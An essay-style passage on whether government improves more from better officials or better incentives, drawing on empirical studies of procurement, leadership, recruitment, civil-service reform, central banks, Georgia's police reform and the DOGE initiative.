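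The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sped up drug approval after the victims of delay became visible. People with AIDS knew which drugs were in trials and that they might die before the trials ended. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters. By 1992 the FDA had adopted a faster route to approval for drugs for serious diseases, based on early signs such as blood test results. That same year Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and typical review times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade. The FDA used the fees mainly to hire hundreds more reviewers, so reviews probably became faster because of the extra staff and the deadlines, not because reviewers had better intentions.

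The pressure sometimes favors approval rather than delay. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after patient groups campaigned for it, although almost none of the agency's outside advisers thought the evidence was good enough. The maker abandoned the drug three years later. Caution isn't always selfish, either. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and President Kennedy gave her a medal.

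A selfless reviewer would approve a promising drug and accept the risk to her career. But if the agency removes reviewers whose approvals go wrong and keeps those who delay, it will have fewer reviewers like her every year. She may also reason that one disaster would make the public distrust the next ten drugs. So good intentions would help reduce excessive delay, but less over time, unless someone also made the harm from delay visible.

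### Serving one district or one agency

Good officials can also fail collectively when each serves only part of the public. Suppose a country has 100 districts, and each could have a project that costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to its residents. The districts split all costs equally, so each pays only $100,000 toward its own project. But if every district builds one, each pays $10 million in total and gets $4 million in benefits, a loss of $6 million.

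A representative who wants exactly what her district wants will vote for its project. Refusing on her own would cost her district $4 million, and it would still have to pay $9.9 million toward other districts' projects. The Econlib essay attributes government deficits partly to this kind of bargain, in which legislators trade votes so that each gets a project at home, while taxpayers too young to vote bear much of the cost. This explanation is probably too simple, since legislators who refuse to raise taxes also cause deficits, and many deficits come from wars and recessions.

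If the officials in the thought experiment cared about the whole country instead, their own voters would have a reason to replace them. The economist Randall Holcombe, one of Besley's critics in Boettke and Coyne's summary, thinks they would fail even sooner, because legislators pass bills by trading favors. A legislator who refuses on principle to trade has nothing to offer, so she can't form a majority.

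Capable agencies can also work against each other. A fire department asks for wide streets so its trucks can get through quickly, while the road safety office wants narrow ones because drivers speed on wide ones. Both want to save lives, and each can be excellent at its own job. Someone responsible for both has to weigh fires against crashes, but in many governments only the mayor or prime minister has that responsibility. The lack of anyone else who can weigh competing aims also makes it hard to build anything when ten bodies must all agree.

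### Whether voters are to blame

Economists usually describe voters as *principals* who hire politicians as their *agents* but can't fully control them. In *Blame the Principals*, on Bet On It, Bryan Caplan objects that voters choose the bad incentives themselves and ignore simple ways to improve them. Voters could pay politicians bonuses for high approval ratings, or for good long-run results, even years after they leave office. They could pay very high salaries and take them away for misconduct. If divided power makes it hard to know whom to blame, they could adopt a parliamentary system. If politicians can't keep their promises, voters could make those promises legally binding. Caplan thinks voters won't do any of this because they are irrational, both about policy and about how to discipline politicians.

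Some of these repairs would be less simple than he suggests. A bonus for high approval ratings would reward popularity, as elections already do, so it would encourage more pandering. Binding promises could also encourage pandering, as they do in Maskin and Tirole's model. Besley adds that rewards for whatever is easiest to measure draw officials away from more valuable work, and that lobbies might offer officials money to offset the rewards. Bonuses for long-run results are more promising because they let officials benefit when their decisions later prove right, although someone would have to decide which results count and how much each politician contributed to them.

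Caplan's more basic point holds despite these objections. Maskin and Tirole assume that voters, though uncertain, are right on average, so the popular action is right at least half the time. Suppose instead that voters think the popular action is right 60 percent of the time, when it is right only 30 percent of the time, as might be the case with a tariff that most people expect to make the country richer. Congruent officials who face election would then make 1.3 right decisions instead of 1.6, while those with tenure would still make 2.0, so accountability does more damage when voters are more mistaken.

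Voters who know little about policy aren't necessarily irrational. One vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person may spend little time studying tariffs. Maskin and Tirole quote the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that the average citizen puts more disciplined effort into a game of bridge than into a political problem. The economist Michael Munger, another critic Boettke and Coyne describe, thinks the problem may be voters' self-interest rather than their ignorance. Most voters earn less than the average, which a few very high incomes pull up, so they may knowingly prefer redistribution to growth.

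If Caplan is right, voters are part of the bad incentives, and the thought experiment doesn't change them. Good officials could try to teach voters, and the Stockholm trial suggests that direct experience sometimes changes people's minds. But officials are unlikely to spend their careers correcting the people who can vote them out, unless they care very little about staying in office.

### If everyone were good

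The thought experiment improves only the officials. Improving everyone would presumably deal with selfish voters too. In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that government would still be necessary, although Madison's line about angels suggests otherwise. Perfectly moral people would still have limited knowledge, and they could disagree about what a moral principle means, how far it extends and how it applies to a particular case.

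Two conscientious neighbors might disagree about whether killing animals for food is murder. If one is sure that it is, she may feel obliged to block the road to the slaughterhouse. Kavka uses a comparison from evolutionary biology to explain why such people might not learn to compromise. If some usually give way in disputes and others never do, those who never give way win more often, newcomers imitate them, and eventually hardly anyone gives way. A third group, who refuse to compromise only with people who have refused to compromise with them, could prevent this if it were large enough.

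One objection is that morally perfect people would agree to accept an arbitrator's rulings. Kavka replies that some would rank another value above keeping the agreement, and would either not promise to obey or break the promise when the stakes were high enough. If the arbitrator could force them to obey, they would have a government.

Other philosophers still side with Madison. *Why not anarchism?* defends what it calls ideal anarchism, a view it also attributes to Jason Brennan, G. A. Cohen, Christopher Freiman and Jacob Levy. It starts from a camping trip like one Cohen described, on which friends share equipment and divide chores without anyone giving orders. The paper argues that this kind of cooperation is more attractive in itself than obedience to a state, and that a large society of morally perfect people could live the same way.

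In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarianism, selfishness, and public goods*, Freiman argues that just people don't need a state and unjust people will run one unjustly. People too selfish to buy an electric car, he reasons, will also be too selfish to study the candidates and vote for a carbon tax. He therefore warns against assuming that real governments will fix what private conscience can't.

Kavka seems right about the first point. Friends on a camping trip have chosen each other and the trip, and can go home if they don't get along, whereas the people of a large country haven't chosen each other and have to share the same rivers, roads and laws. Freiman's second point is a fair warning, but his argument is too quick, because the same person can behave quite differently under different rules. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of someone who would donate only $50 to a cause alone but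 would vote for a $100 tax to fund it if everyone like him had to pay too. Voting for the tax costs him almost nothing unless it passes, and then everyone contributes.

In *Governing Angels*, a book he died before finishing, Kavka also meant to dispute Madison's claim that angels could govern without controls. His argument about disagreement applies to the thought experiment. Able officials who all want what an informed public would want would still disagree about what that is. They would need votes, courts and a way to reverse decisions because some of them would be wrong.

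### What better people would and wouldn't cure

The table sorts the failures by how much replacing every official would help. It also includes the ignorance that Richard Nelson blamed for the slow progress of schools and other social programs.

| Failure | Would good officials end it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and bribery | Yes | Nothing else, while they stayed good |
| Favoritism toward friends and donors | Mostly | Separating donors from decisions |
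| Carelessness | Mostly | Enough staff and time |
| Pandering | Only if they cared little for office or voters trusted them | Faster feedback, or tenure for technical decisions |
| Honest advice that sounds biased | No | Checking advisers' past advice |
| Promises that are too painful to keep | No, and kindness could make it worse | Rules that later governments can't easily break |
| Too much fear of visible mistakes | Partly | Publishing the cost of delay |
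| Each official serving one district or agency | No | Giving the decision to someone who answers to all sides |
| Not knowing what works | No | Research and experiments |
| Sincere disagreement | No | Voting and courts |

How much the new officials would achieve depends on which of these failures are most common in their country. Where ministers steal the road budget and sell government jobs, honest replacements could make a large difference within a few years without changing any law. Denmark has little theft to stop, and most of its remaining failures probably come from the lower part of the table. This is a reason to expect the selection of officials to matter more in badly governed countries, although we can't tell from the model how much more.

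The new officials could also change some of the rules. A good cabinet could set up an audit office, publish the cost of delays or give one person authority over both the fire department and the road safety office. It would have a much harder time changing a rule that voters or powerful lobbies like, since those groups could remove the cabinet before it made the change.

Unless the rules changed, the improvement might not last. At the next election, some of the officials who had refused to pander would lose to rivals who pandered, and agencies would keep promoting reviewers who had never approved a bad drug. Geoffrey Brennan (2009), in *Politics, Selection and the Public Interest*, raises the possibility that the way a country selects its officials may affect people's character as well as their behavior. If voters reliably rewarded honesty, ambitious people might more often try to become honest,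 but the present rules would give them little reason to.

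## What happened when governments changed their people or their incentives

Officials change jobs, retire and die, and governments sometimes change how they recruit or reward them. Economists have used these changes to estimate how much an official's performance depends on the person and how much on the conditions of the job. They mostly study work with a result that is easy to measure, such as the price a government pays for printer paper. No country has run the full thought experiment by replacing all its officials overnight while keeping its old rules.

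### A new person in the same job

A government buyer's job is easy to judge, since a hospital that needs paper should get it as cheaply as possible. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. They grouped the contracts by wording to compare prices for nearly identical goods. Each purchase involved an organization, such as a school or ministry, and a procurement officer who wrote the announcement and helped run the auction. Many officers worked with several organizations, and many organizations used several officers, so the researchers could track prices when an organization switched officers. Prices fell sharply when the new officer was more effective.

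Officers and organizations together account for 39 percent of the variation in prices, about half each. Roughly a fifth of the variation therefore depends on which officer did the buying, even though all the officers worked under the same federal law and apparently earned flat salaries.

The 39 percent measures how much prices differ, so Best and colleagues estimate the savings from better buyers separately. They calculate that Russia would spend about 12 percent less, or $10 billion a year, if the worst quarter of buyers became as good as those at the 75th percentile. Good buyers set lower maximum prices and attract more bidders. Measures of corruption did not help predict who got good prices. If those measures are accurate, replacing buyers with honest ones would save little unless the new buyers were also skilled at the work.

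Office managers also differ in how productive they make their offices. *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia 2022) followed managers who moved between offices of Italy's social security agency, which processes claims for pensions, unemployment benefits and other welfare programs. A manager one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six colleagues, raised an office's output per worker by 10 percent without reducing the quality of service.

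These managers could not hire or fire at will. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a good manager arrived, perhaps because the manager gave the more prestigious tasks to younger and more productive colleagues. The office then handled about as many claims with fewer people. Differences between managers explain only 9 percent of the variation in productivity, about a third as much as lasting differences between offices. The agency tends to send its best managers to its least productive offices. Fenizia estimates that sending them to the largest and most productive offices would raise total output by at least 6.9 percent without replacing anyone, though it would widen the gap between good and bad offices.

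### When a leader dies

National leaders are harder to study, because elections and coups often follow a boom or a slump. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by looking at 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. It compared each country's growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after.

Some of the changes were dramatic. Mozambique's income shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death. But growth also swings for reasons that have nothing to do with leaders, so Jones and Olken asked whether the swings around deaths were larger than usual. Their estimate of how much a leader who is one standard deviation better adds to yearly growth is

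θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

where σ is how much growth normally varies from year to year in these countries, *T* is the number of years they compare on each side of the death, and *J* is the variance of the change in growth around deaths, divided by its normal variance. If leaders made no difference, *J* would be about 1. They found σ = 6 percentage points and *J* = 1.31, and with *T* = 5 the formula gives about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that would make a country about 16 percent richer.

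The effect comes from autocracies, where it is about 2.1 points a year, and it is strongest where the autocrat faces no parties or legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. One explanation is that courts, parties and parliaments limit both the harm and the good a leader can do. Another is that successive democratic leaders resemble each other, in which case the test would not detect an effect even if leaders mattered.

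Later studies disagree about which leaders matter. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) developed a stricter test to rule out chance and still found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. They found much less for American governors and mayors, according to UChicago News. In *Leader Value Added*, William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that few individual leaders made a statistically significant difference to growth, and that autocrats were no more likely to do so than democratic leaders. They also found that growth during a leader's time in office is nearly useless as a measure of what the leader contributed, so voters can't use it to decide which leaders to keep, even if leaders matter a great deal.

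### Who applies

Some economic models predict that politics will attract less able people, because talented people would have to give up better careers to enter it. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues tested this in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2016), using data from Sweden, where the army used to assess the intelligence and leadership potential of nearly all young men. They linked these scores to records of about 200,000 people who ran for office between 1982 and 2010.

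Contrary to the prediction, local politicians scored higher than the population. Those who won seats scored higher than those who were only nominated, and mayors scored higher still. Family privilege can't explain the result, because the politicians' parents had almost the same range of incomes and occupations as everyone else's, and the politicians outscored their own brothers and sisters by nearly as much as they outscored the public.

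Pay probably doesn't explain much of it either, because most Swedish local politicians have other jobs and get paid only for time in meetings. Dal Bó and colleagues credit much of it to the parties, which seem to promote their more able members. But Sweden is unusually well governed, and good government may attract able politicians as well as result from having them.

Pay matters more for full-time jobs. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) studied a Mexican recruitment drive that offered randomly assigned salaries at different sites. Higher salaries attracted applicants with higher IQs who were no less inclined toward public service, and made people more likely to accept the job. The researchers estimate that a 10 percent higher wage brings in about 20 percent more recruits, and that better pay helps fill posts in unattractive places. The study did not measure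 what the recruits went on to achieve.

An experiment in Zambia followed recruits into their jobs. The government was hiring health workers for a new position in rural communities. Its advertisements emphasized career opportunities in some districts and service to the community in others, and 1,585 people in 48 districts applied, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*. Everyone hired then had the same incentives, so any later difference in their work had to come from the kind of person each advertisement attracted.

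*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) found that the career advertisements attracted applicants who cared less about helping others, as critics of such incentives fear, but only among the less talented applicants, whom the government mostly didn't hire. The extra people it hired were more talented and just as public-spirited. Rewording an advertisement costs almost nothing, yet in an earlier version of the study, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) report that health workers from the career group made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. Child malnutrition in their areas was 25 percent lower.

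Italy capped top public salaries in 2014. Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* that managers subject to the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and that the most productive were especially likely to leave. They estimate that the cap made public management about 2 percent less productive and saved only 0.1 percent of public employment costs.

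Opportunities for corruption also attract people to office. Dal Bó and Finan's 2018 review, *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection*, concludes that higher official pay tends to improve the pool of candidates, while more chances to profit illegally make it worse. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) studied Brazilian towns that received larger federal transfers because their populations were just above a legal threshold. The extra money led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. Incentives therefore affect who becomes an official, which the thought experiment leaves out.

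### The same people under different conditions

British colonial governors show what can happen when only the incentives change. Until 1930, the colonial secretary in London could use patronage to decide who governed which colony. In a 2018 study of governors between 1854 and 1966, the economist Guo Xu compared years when a governor had social ties to the secretary, such as shared ancestry or the same school, with years when he didn't. A governor could gain or lose these ties without doing anything himself, because the secretary changed.

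British colonial governors with a friend in office got larger colonies and salaries about 10 percent higher. They also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These gaps disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments. Xu compared the same governor with and without a friend in office, so bad character alone can't explain the difference. But people living in a colony might not have agreed that a governor who collected more tax was governing better.

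Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran a more direct test, published in 2021, with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Normally a government accountant had to approve an officer's purchases, and could ask for more documents or delay approval until the end of the financial year. The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. The first got more freedom, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents an accountant could demand. The second could win a bonus for getting good value, the third got both changes, and the fourth carried on as before.

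Giving officers more freedom without a bonus reduced prices by 9 percent without reducing quality. The bonus had little effect on average, but it helped where the accountant approved purchases promptly. That makes sense, because an officer can't do much to earn a bonus while waiting for someone else to approve a purchase. The approval rules existed to prevent theft, but in Punjab they cost more than they saved. In a place with corrupt buyers and honest accountants, the same reform could easily raise prices.

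Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger found a similar pattern in Nigeria's civil service. Their 2018 study used engineers' reports on 4,700 public projects, such as wells and roads, many of which nobody had started. Completion rates were 18 percent higher in organizations that scored one standard deviation higher on giving staff autonomy, and 14 percent lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. These are only correlations, and managers may watch staff more closely because projects are failing. The experiment in Punjab makes it more plausible that the lower completion rates are partly due to monitoring itself.

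A rule can sometimes make up for weak officials, so giving officials more freedom isn't always better. To favor domestic goods, Russia began paying winners of some auctions only 85 percent of their bid if they supplied foreign goods. Best and colleagues found that this saved 12 percent when the least effective quarter of buyers ran the auctions, because it drew Russian firms into auctions that had attracted few bidders. With the most effective quarter it saved 0.7 percent, and some of the best buyers paid more. The rule was worth most where the officials were worst, whereas in the pandering model good officials and freedom from elections were worth more together. A reformer therefore needs to know who will carry out a rule before choosing it.

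### Governors who can't run again

Elections also give politicians an incentive, which American term limits remove on a fixed date. Besley compared the political views of governors with those of their citizens in 18 states with term limits between 1960 and 1993. The average gap was about 18 points on one 0-to-100 scale and about 21 on another. Governors paid more than roughly the median salary were 2.2 to 2.5 points closer to their citizens.

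Governors who could not run again were also closer to their citizens' views, by 0.8 points on one scale and 2 on the other, although the smaller difference could be due to chance. If only fear of the next election kept governors close to voters' views, these governors should have been further away. Besley attributes the result to selection, since voters had already re-elected them. He calls his evidence crude, and states chose how much to pay their governors. Sharing voters' views is also not the same as governing well, since a governor who panders would score well on this measure.

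A 2011 study by James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose separates the two effects better, because some states have allowed governors only one term and others two. Among governors in the same term, those who could run again had faster economic growth, lower taxes and lower borrowing costs, which suggests that the prospect of re-election improves performance. Second-term governors who could not run again also did better than first-term governors who could not, presumably because voters had kept the better ones, though experience may also have helped.

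### Able staff and bad procedures

Statistical studies rarely show why good people get bad results. In *Culture eats policy* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, describes how the US Air Force hired Raytheon to write software for new GPS satellites. The project was late and billions of dollars over budget. The engineers could have sent data to the ground using a simple method built into almost every operating system. Instead they passed it through a complicated program called an enterprise service bus, which made it arrive too late.

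The engineers knew this was a terrible idea, but their contract required it. No law had ever required it. The requirement came from an Air Force policy document, which followed a Defense Department document. That document followed a 434-page federal guide from 1999, which mentions the program five times, always in charts or diagrams of possible components.

According to Matthew Weaver, an engineer the government sent to help, removing the program would have meant asking dozens of people to risk their jobs over a recommendation they didn't understand, and a single refusal was enough to keep it. Pahlka traces this caution to two kinds of accountability. When a project fails, Congress holds hearings, as it did ten times in one month of 2013 over HealthCare.gov. The hearings are humiliating, but Congress can't fire a career civil servant. She can, however, lose a promotion or her job if auditors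 find that she skipped a step in the procedure. Some civil servants follow bad procedures because they believe in their agency's mission and want to stay and serve it.

The same caution can keep able people out. Jack Cable was 17 when he beat more than 600 other security researchers in a contest to find flaws in the Pentagon's software. When he applied to work there, a personnel officer rejected him as "not minimally qualified" because his résumé listed the programming tools he used instead of the phrases in the job description. Another advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. Almost half of the federal government's openly advertised job competitions end without a hire. Officials have since designed a process in which experts in the field assess applicants. Pahlka reports that it works much better, but agencies don't have to use it and have been slow to do so.

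The journalist Ian Dunt makes a similar complaint about Britain in his book *How Westminster Works... and Why It Doesn't* (2023), for which he interviewed more than 100 people, and in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. For example, if an opposition member of Parliament wants to improve a bill, the government's majority will defeat her amendment however good it is, so she has little reason to write a careful one and might as well shout insults. In the House of Lords, the government has no majority and many members are experts without a party, so ministers have to persuade them. Dunt considers this unelected chamber by far the most effective part of the system. Its members and incentives both differ from those of the Commons, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

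Dunt's account of the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 blames people as well as procedures. France began evacuating in May and finished in July. Britain did not create its system for Afghans who had helped it without working for it directly, such as judges and women's rights campaigners, until five days after the city fell in August. Raphael Marshall, an official who went to help, found thousands of emails pleading for rescue that nobody was reading. He was probably the best-informed person on the team, and he had read only one popular book about Afghanistan. According to Dunt, in the final hours the foreign secretary refused to consider urgent cases until officials had put them in a properly formatted table. A better minister and a few officials who knew the country might have saved lives under the same rules. Dunt now thinks his book gave too little weight to individual decency and competence.

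Stories like these show how delays like Punjab's could also happen in much richer countries. They can't show how common the problem is, because people tend to tell the most absurd ones.

### How large the gains are

| Change | People or conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's worst quarter of buyers match good ones | People | Spending 12% lower |
| An Italian office gets a much better manager | People | Output per worker 10% higher |
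| Zambia advertises a career in health work | People | 29% more household visits |
| An autocracy gets a much better leader | People | Growth 2.1 points a year higher |
| Punjab gives buyers more freedom | Conditions | Prices 9% lower |
| Punjab offers buyers a bonus | Conditions | Little change on average |
| Russia's weakest buyers apply the preference for domestic goods | Conditions | Prices 12% lower |

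In routine work, better people and better conditions each seem to improve results by about a tenth, so these studies give little support to the view that only one of them matters. The gains from better people are partly hypothetical, because Italy can't staff every office with managers better than five in six of their present colleagues. The gains from better conditions in Punjab came from officers the government already employed.

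A tenth is also small compared with the excess cost of New York's subways, much of which comes from decisions involving many officials.

### Work that is harder to measure

Fenizia describes the tasks in the Italian offices she studied as "extremely mechanical", which made them possible to measure. Preparing for a pandemic or deciding how to regulate a new technology is far less mechanical and depends more on judgment, so able people might make a bigger difference. But such work also requires more people to agree, and mistakes take longer to show, so one able person might achieve less.

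Hospitals are somewhere in between, and the evidence on them is mixed. Fenizia cites a study by Katharina Janke and colleagues, who found that chief executives of large English public hospitals did not systematically improve a broad index of performance. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, by Muñoz and Otero, examines a reform in Chile that introduced open competition and better pay for public hospital directors. The reform reduced patient deaths by about 8 percent, and managers with relevant training replaced many doctors who had none. Both results can be right, because the English study looked at ordinary changes of chief executive, while Chile changed how it chose and paid its directors. Zambia's health workers also did varied, unsupervised work, and better recruits made a large difference there.

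The studies of buyers, claims offices and hospitals cannot test the pandering model, because the officials in them don't face voters. The studies of governors come closest, but they measure ideology, taxes and growth, and cannot show whether a governor chose a popular policy knowing it was a mistake.

### Why nobody has tested a whole government

The main obstacle to studying this is that nobody is randomly assigned to become a politician, as Dal Bó and Finan point out. Researchers can randomize an advertisement or study what happens after a leader dies, but they can't randomly give one country a cabinet, legislature and civil service that share the public's goals and leave another unchanged.

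Adding up the smaller studies doesn't solve this, because they mostly change a few people while everyone around them stays the same. Suppose a project succeeds only if ten officials each do their part well, and each does so 80 percent of the time. The project succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If one official improves to 95 percent, that rises to about 13 percent, a gain a researcher might easily miss. If all ten improve to 95 percent, it rises to 60 percent. If government often works like this, studies of single officials greatly understate the effect of the change imagined in the thought experiment.

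These findings could also overstate how much abler people would help. A government that hired the ablest people everywhere would take them from hospitals, schools and companies that need them too. Excellent managers might also run into the same limit as Raytheon's engineers, who all knew the right answer but couldn't use it.

A change of government is the closest most voters come to seeing the thought experiment tried. In *The stakeholder state, not inadequate politicians, is the problem*, David Willetts writes that Britain's Labour Party believed the country's problem was bad and incompetent Conservatives, and that decent, well-intentioned ministers would solve it. He finds it more plausible that politicians have given too much power to a coalition of outside interests, and he thinks they can take it back. As a former Conservative minister, Willetts is not a neutral judge of a Labour government.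 A British election also replaces only about a hundred ministers and leaves around half a million civil servants in place, so Labour's difficulties since it won in 2024 are weak evidence about what replacing everyone would do. Governments that have replaced far more of their staff have usually changed laws and pay at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the new people contributed.

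## Can governance be improved on purpose?

Even someone who is sure that governance is the main limit on a good future has little reason to work on it if deliberate reform usually fails. A reformer doesn't need to know whether new people or new rules caused an improvement, as long as the change works and other governments can repeat it.

### Merit hiring in the United States

For much of the nineteenth century, American presidents gave federal jobs to party supporters, who had to campaign for the party and give it part of their salaries. In 1881, a man who thought he was owed a job shot President James Garfield. The Pendleton Act of 1883 banned the forced contributions and required competitive exams, at first for about a tenth of federal jobs, including those in post offices and customs districts with at least 50 employees.

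Post offices are convenient to study because they all did the same work and recorded their mistakes. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) compares cities that came under the Pendleton Act in 1883 and 1893 with cities that it didn't yet cover. In the covered cities, delivery errors fell by 15 to 20 percent and carriers handled more mail each. The exams don't seem to be the reason, since the new recruits had much the same backgrounds as the old ones. Before the reform, many clerks and carriers lost their jobs around each presidential election, and the gains were largest in election years. In the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu attributes most of the improvement to lower turnover.

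The same law achieved less in the customs service. Moreira and Pérez (2021), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found that the exams brought in better-qualified people there and that turnover over two years fell by 27 percent. But the reformed districts collected no more revenue per dollar spent. The Act exempted jobs below a certain salary, so politicians created more of them, and the share of employees in exempt jobs nearly doubled. Politicians also kept choosing the head of each district.

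These results conflict less than they seem to. The customs study covers only a few districts, so its estimate is imprecise. Aneja and Xu note that its margin of error includes an improvement like the one in the post offices.

Congress considered a civil service bill as early as 1865, but party self-interest blocked reform for 18 years. Congress passed a bill only after the Republicans did badly in the 1882 elections and began to fear losing the presidency, which gave them a reason to protect the officials they had already appointed. Later presidents extended the Act to more jobs, often shortly before leaving office, to protect their own appointees.

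### Independent central banks

Kydland and Prescott showed that a government that promises low inflation is tempted to break that promise. One remedy is to let somebody else set interest rates, as New Zealand did in 1989. Its central bank agreed on an inflation target with the government and then decided for itself how to meet it. Inflation had averaged more than 10 percent over the previous two decades, and by 1991 it was below 3 percent.

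In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth. Adam Posen objected that a country where powerful groups hate inflation will probably have both low inflation and an independent bank, so the bank may not be the cause. Britain offers a better test, because hardly anyone expected the new government to give the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. Within weeks, investors' long-run inflation expectations fell by roughly half a percentage point, judging by the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds. That is a good result for a decision that cost the government almost nothing, though inflation was already falling in most rich countries in the 1990s.

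A government can also undo the reform. Turkey made its central bank independent in 2001, and inflation fell from over 50 percent to single digits within three years. President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021. The law still gave the bank the power to set rates, but inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

Central banking suits this kind of reform unusually well. A central bank has one main goal, anyone can measure the result, and a small committee can change interest rates on its own, whereas reforming schools or policing requires the cooperation of thousands of teachers or police officers.

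### Georgia after 2003

Georgia came much closer to replacing everyone at once. Its traffic police lived on bribes from drivers and passed part of the money to their superiors. After protesters forced out the president in 2003, Mikheil Saakashvili's government dismissed the entire traffic force of about 16,000 people. It built a smaller patrol police through open recruitment, paid the new officers several times as much, and sent undercover inspectors to check on them.

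The government also cut the number of business licenses and permits from about 900 to roughly 150, which gave officials fewer opportunities to demand bribes. By 2010, only about 3 percent of Georgians told Transparency International that they had paid a bribe in the past year, similar to the rate in some of Europe's richest countries.

Georgia replaced officials, raised pay and changed the rules all at once, and in unusual circumstances. Saakashvili had won 96 percent of the vote, the old officials were too discredited to resist, and foreign donors helped pay the first higher salaries. Still, Georgia shows that in two or three years a poor country can end a kind of corruption that many people had considered part of its culture.

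### The Department of Government Efficiency

The United States attempted its own rapid reform in January 2025. President Trump's order *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025) took over an existing office of software engineers and gave it the job of modernizing federal technology to make government more productive. Each agency had to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer, to advise its head. The main temporary organization was due to close on July 4, 2026.

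In practice DOGE, led at first by the businessman Elon Musk, mostly made cuts. Its savings target fell from $2 trillion to $1 trillion and then to $150 billion, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that supported its aims. It eventually claimed to have saved $215 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the $110 billion of this that DOGE attributed to contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reports that $27.4 billion of the claimed savings came from contracts that nobody had terminated. One of them, for computer support at military clinics, accounted for $1.7 billion, although DOGE had agreed to leave it alone. GAO couldn't verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the claimed savings on grants.

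The auditors also examined 21 contracts in detail and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million. DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion in savings from just two of those contracts. More savings may follow because the Air Force lowered the ceiling on one large contract by $3.75 billion, but it can raise the ceiling again if it needs the work.

Total federal spending was about $248 billion higher in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, after inflation, according to Cato's analysts. Most of the money goes to programs such as pensions and health care that only Congress can cut, while salaries account for about 8 percent. DOGE did shrink the workforce. Federal employment fell by 271,000, or 9 percent, by November 2025, which Cato considers the fastest peacetime reduction on record. Agencies then began to refill some of the jobs, posting more than 104,000 openings in the first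 five months of 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026).

Courts disagreed about how much DOGE could legally do. One judge blocked it from dismantling the foreign aid agency USAID, but an appeals court let it continue, finding that Musk had acted as an adviser to the president (PBS's *Federal appeals court clears way for DOGE to continue making cuts*). In May 2026 another judge ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel thousands of humanities grants. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that the staff responsible, who were in their twenties, had not read the applications and had used ChatGPT to help write reasons for canceling the grants. In October a judge found that the federal personnel office had broken privacy law by giving DOGE access to millions of people's records (Rogelberg 2026, Fortune).

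DOGE still has defenders. In *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026), Ron Sanders, a former federal personnel official, said that it takes an outsider to ask hard questions, though insiders have to help answer them. Elizabeth Linos, who studies public management at Harvard, said in the same article that agencies had lost expertise and that waiting times were rising. Musk called DOGE "a little bit successful" and said he wouldn't do it again.

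Georgia also dismissed people very quickly, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference. Georgia's government had a clear idea of what the new police should do, hired people to do it, and controlled parliament, so it could change the law. DOGE had little authority over most of the budget and no comparable plan for replacing the people who left.

### Why reforms fail

Wayne Crews, who studies regulation at a free-market think tank, told Bogardus and Waldman that statutes, lawsuits, congressional interests and established groups protect much of the administrative state. He concluded that a temporary project can't achieve lasting reform without changing these. But changing them usually requires the consent of people who benefit from them. Legislators who won under one voting system have reason to keep it. Similarly, rulers may block an industry that would make the country richer but cost them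 power. The Pendleton Act passed when the people in power expected to lose it, and Georgia's reforms came after its former leaders had lost power.

Other reforms pass easily but change nothing. A government sets up an anti-corruption commission or adopts a model budget law because that is what good governments have. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments in poor countries stay weak, call this *isomorphic mimicry*, because the government copies the form of an institution without its function. They compare it to harmless snakes that have evolved the stripes of a venomous one. Uganda, for example, earned a nearly perfect score for its anti-corruption laws from the monitoring group Global Integrity, but the gap between those laws and actual practice was among the widest the group found.

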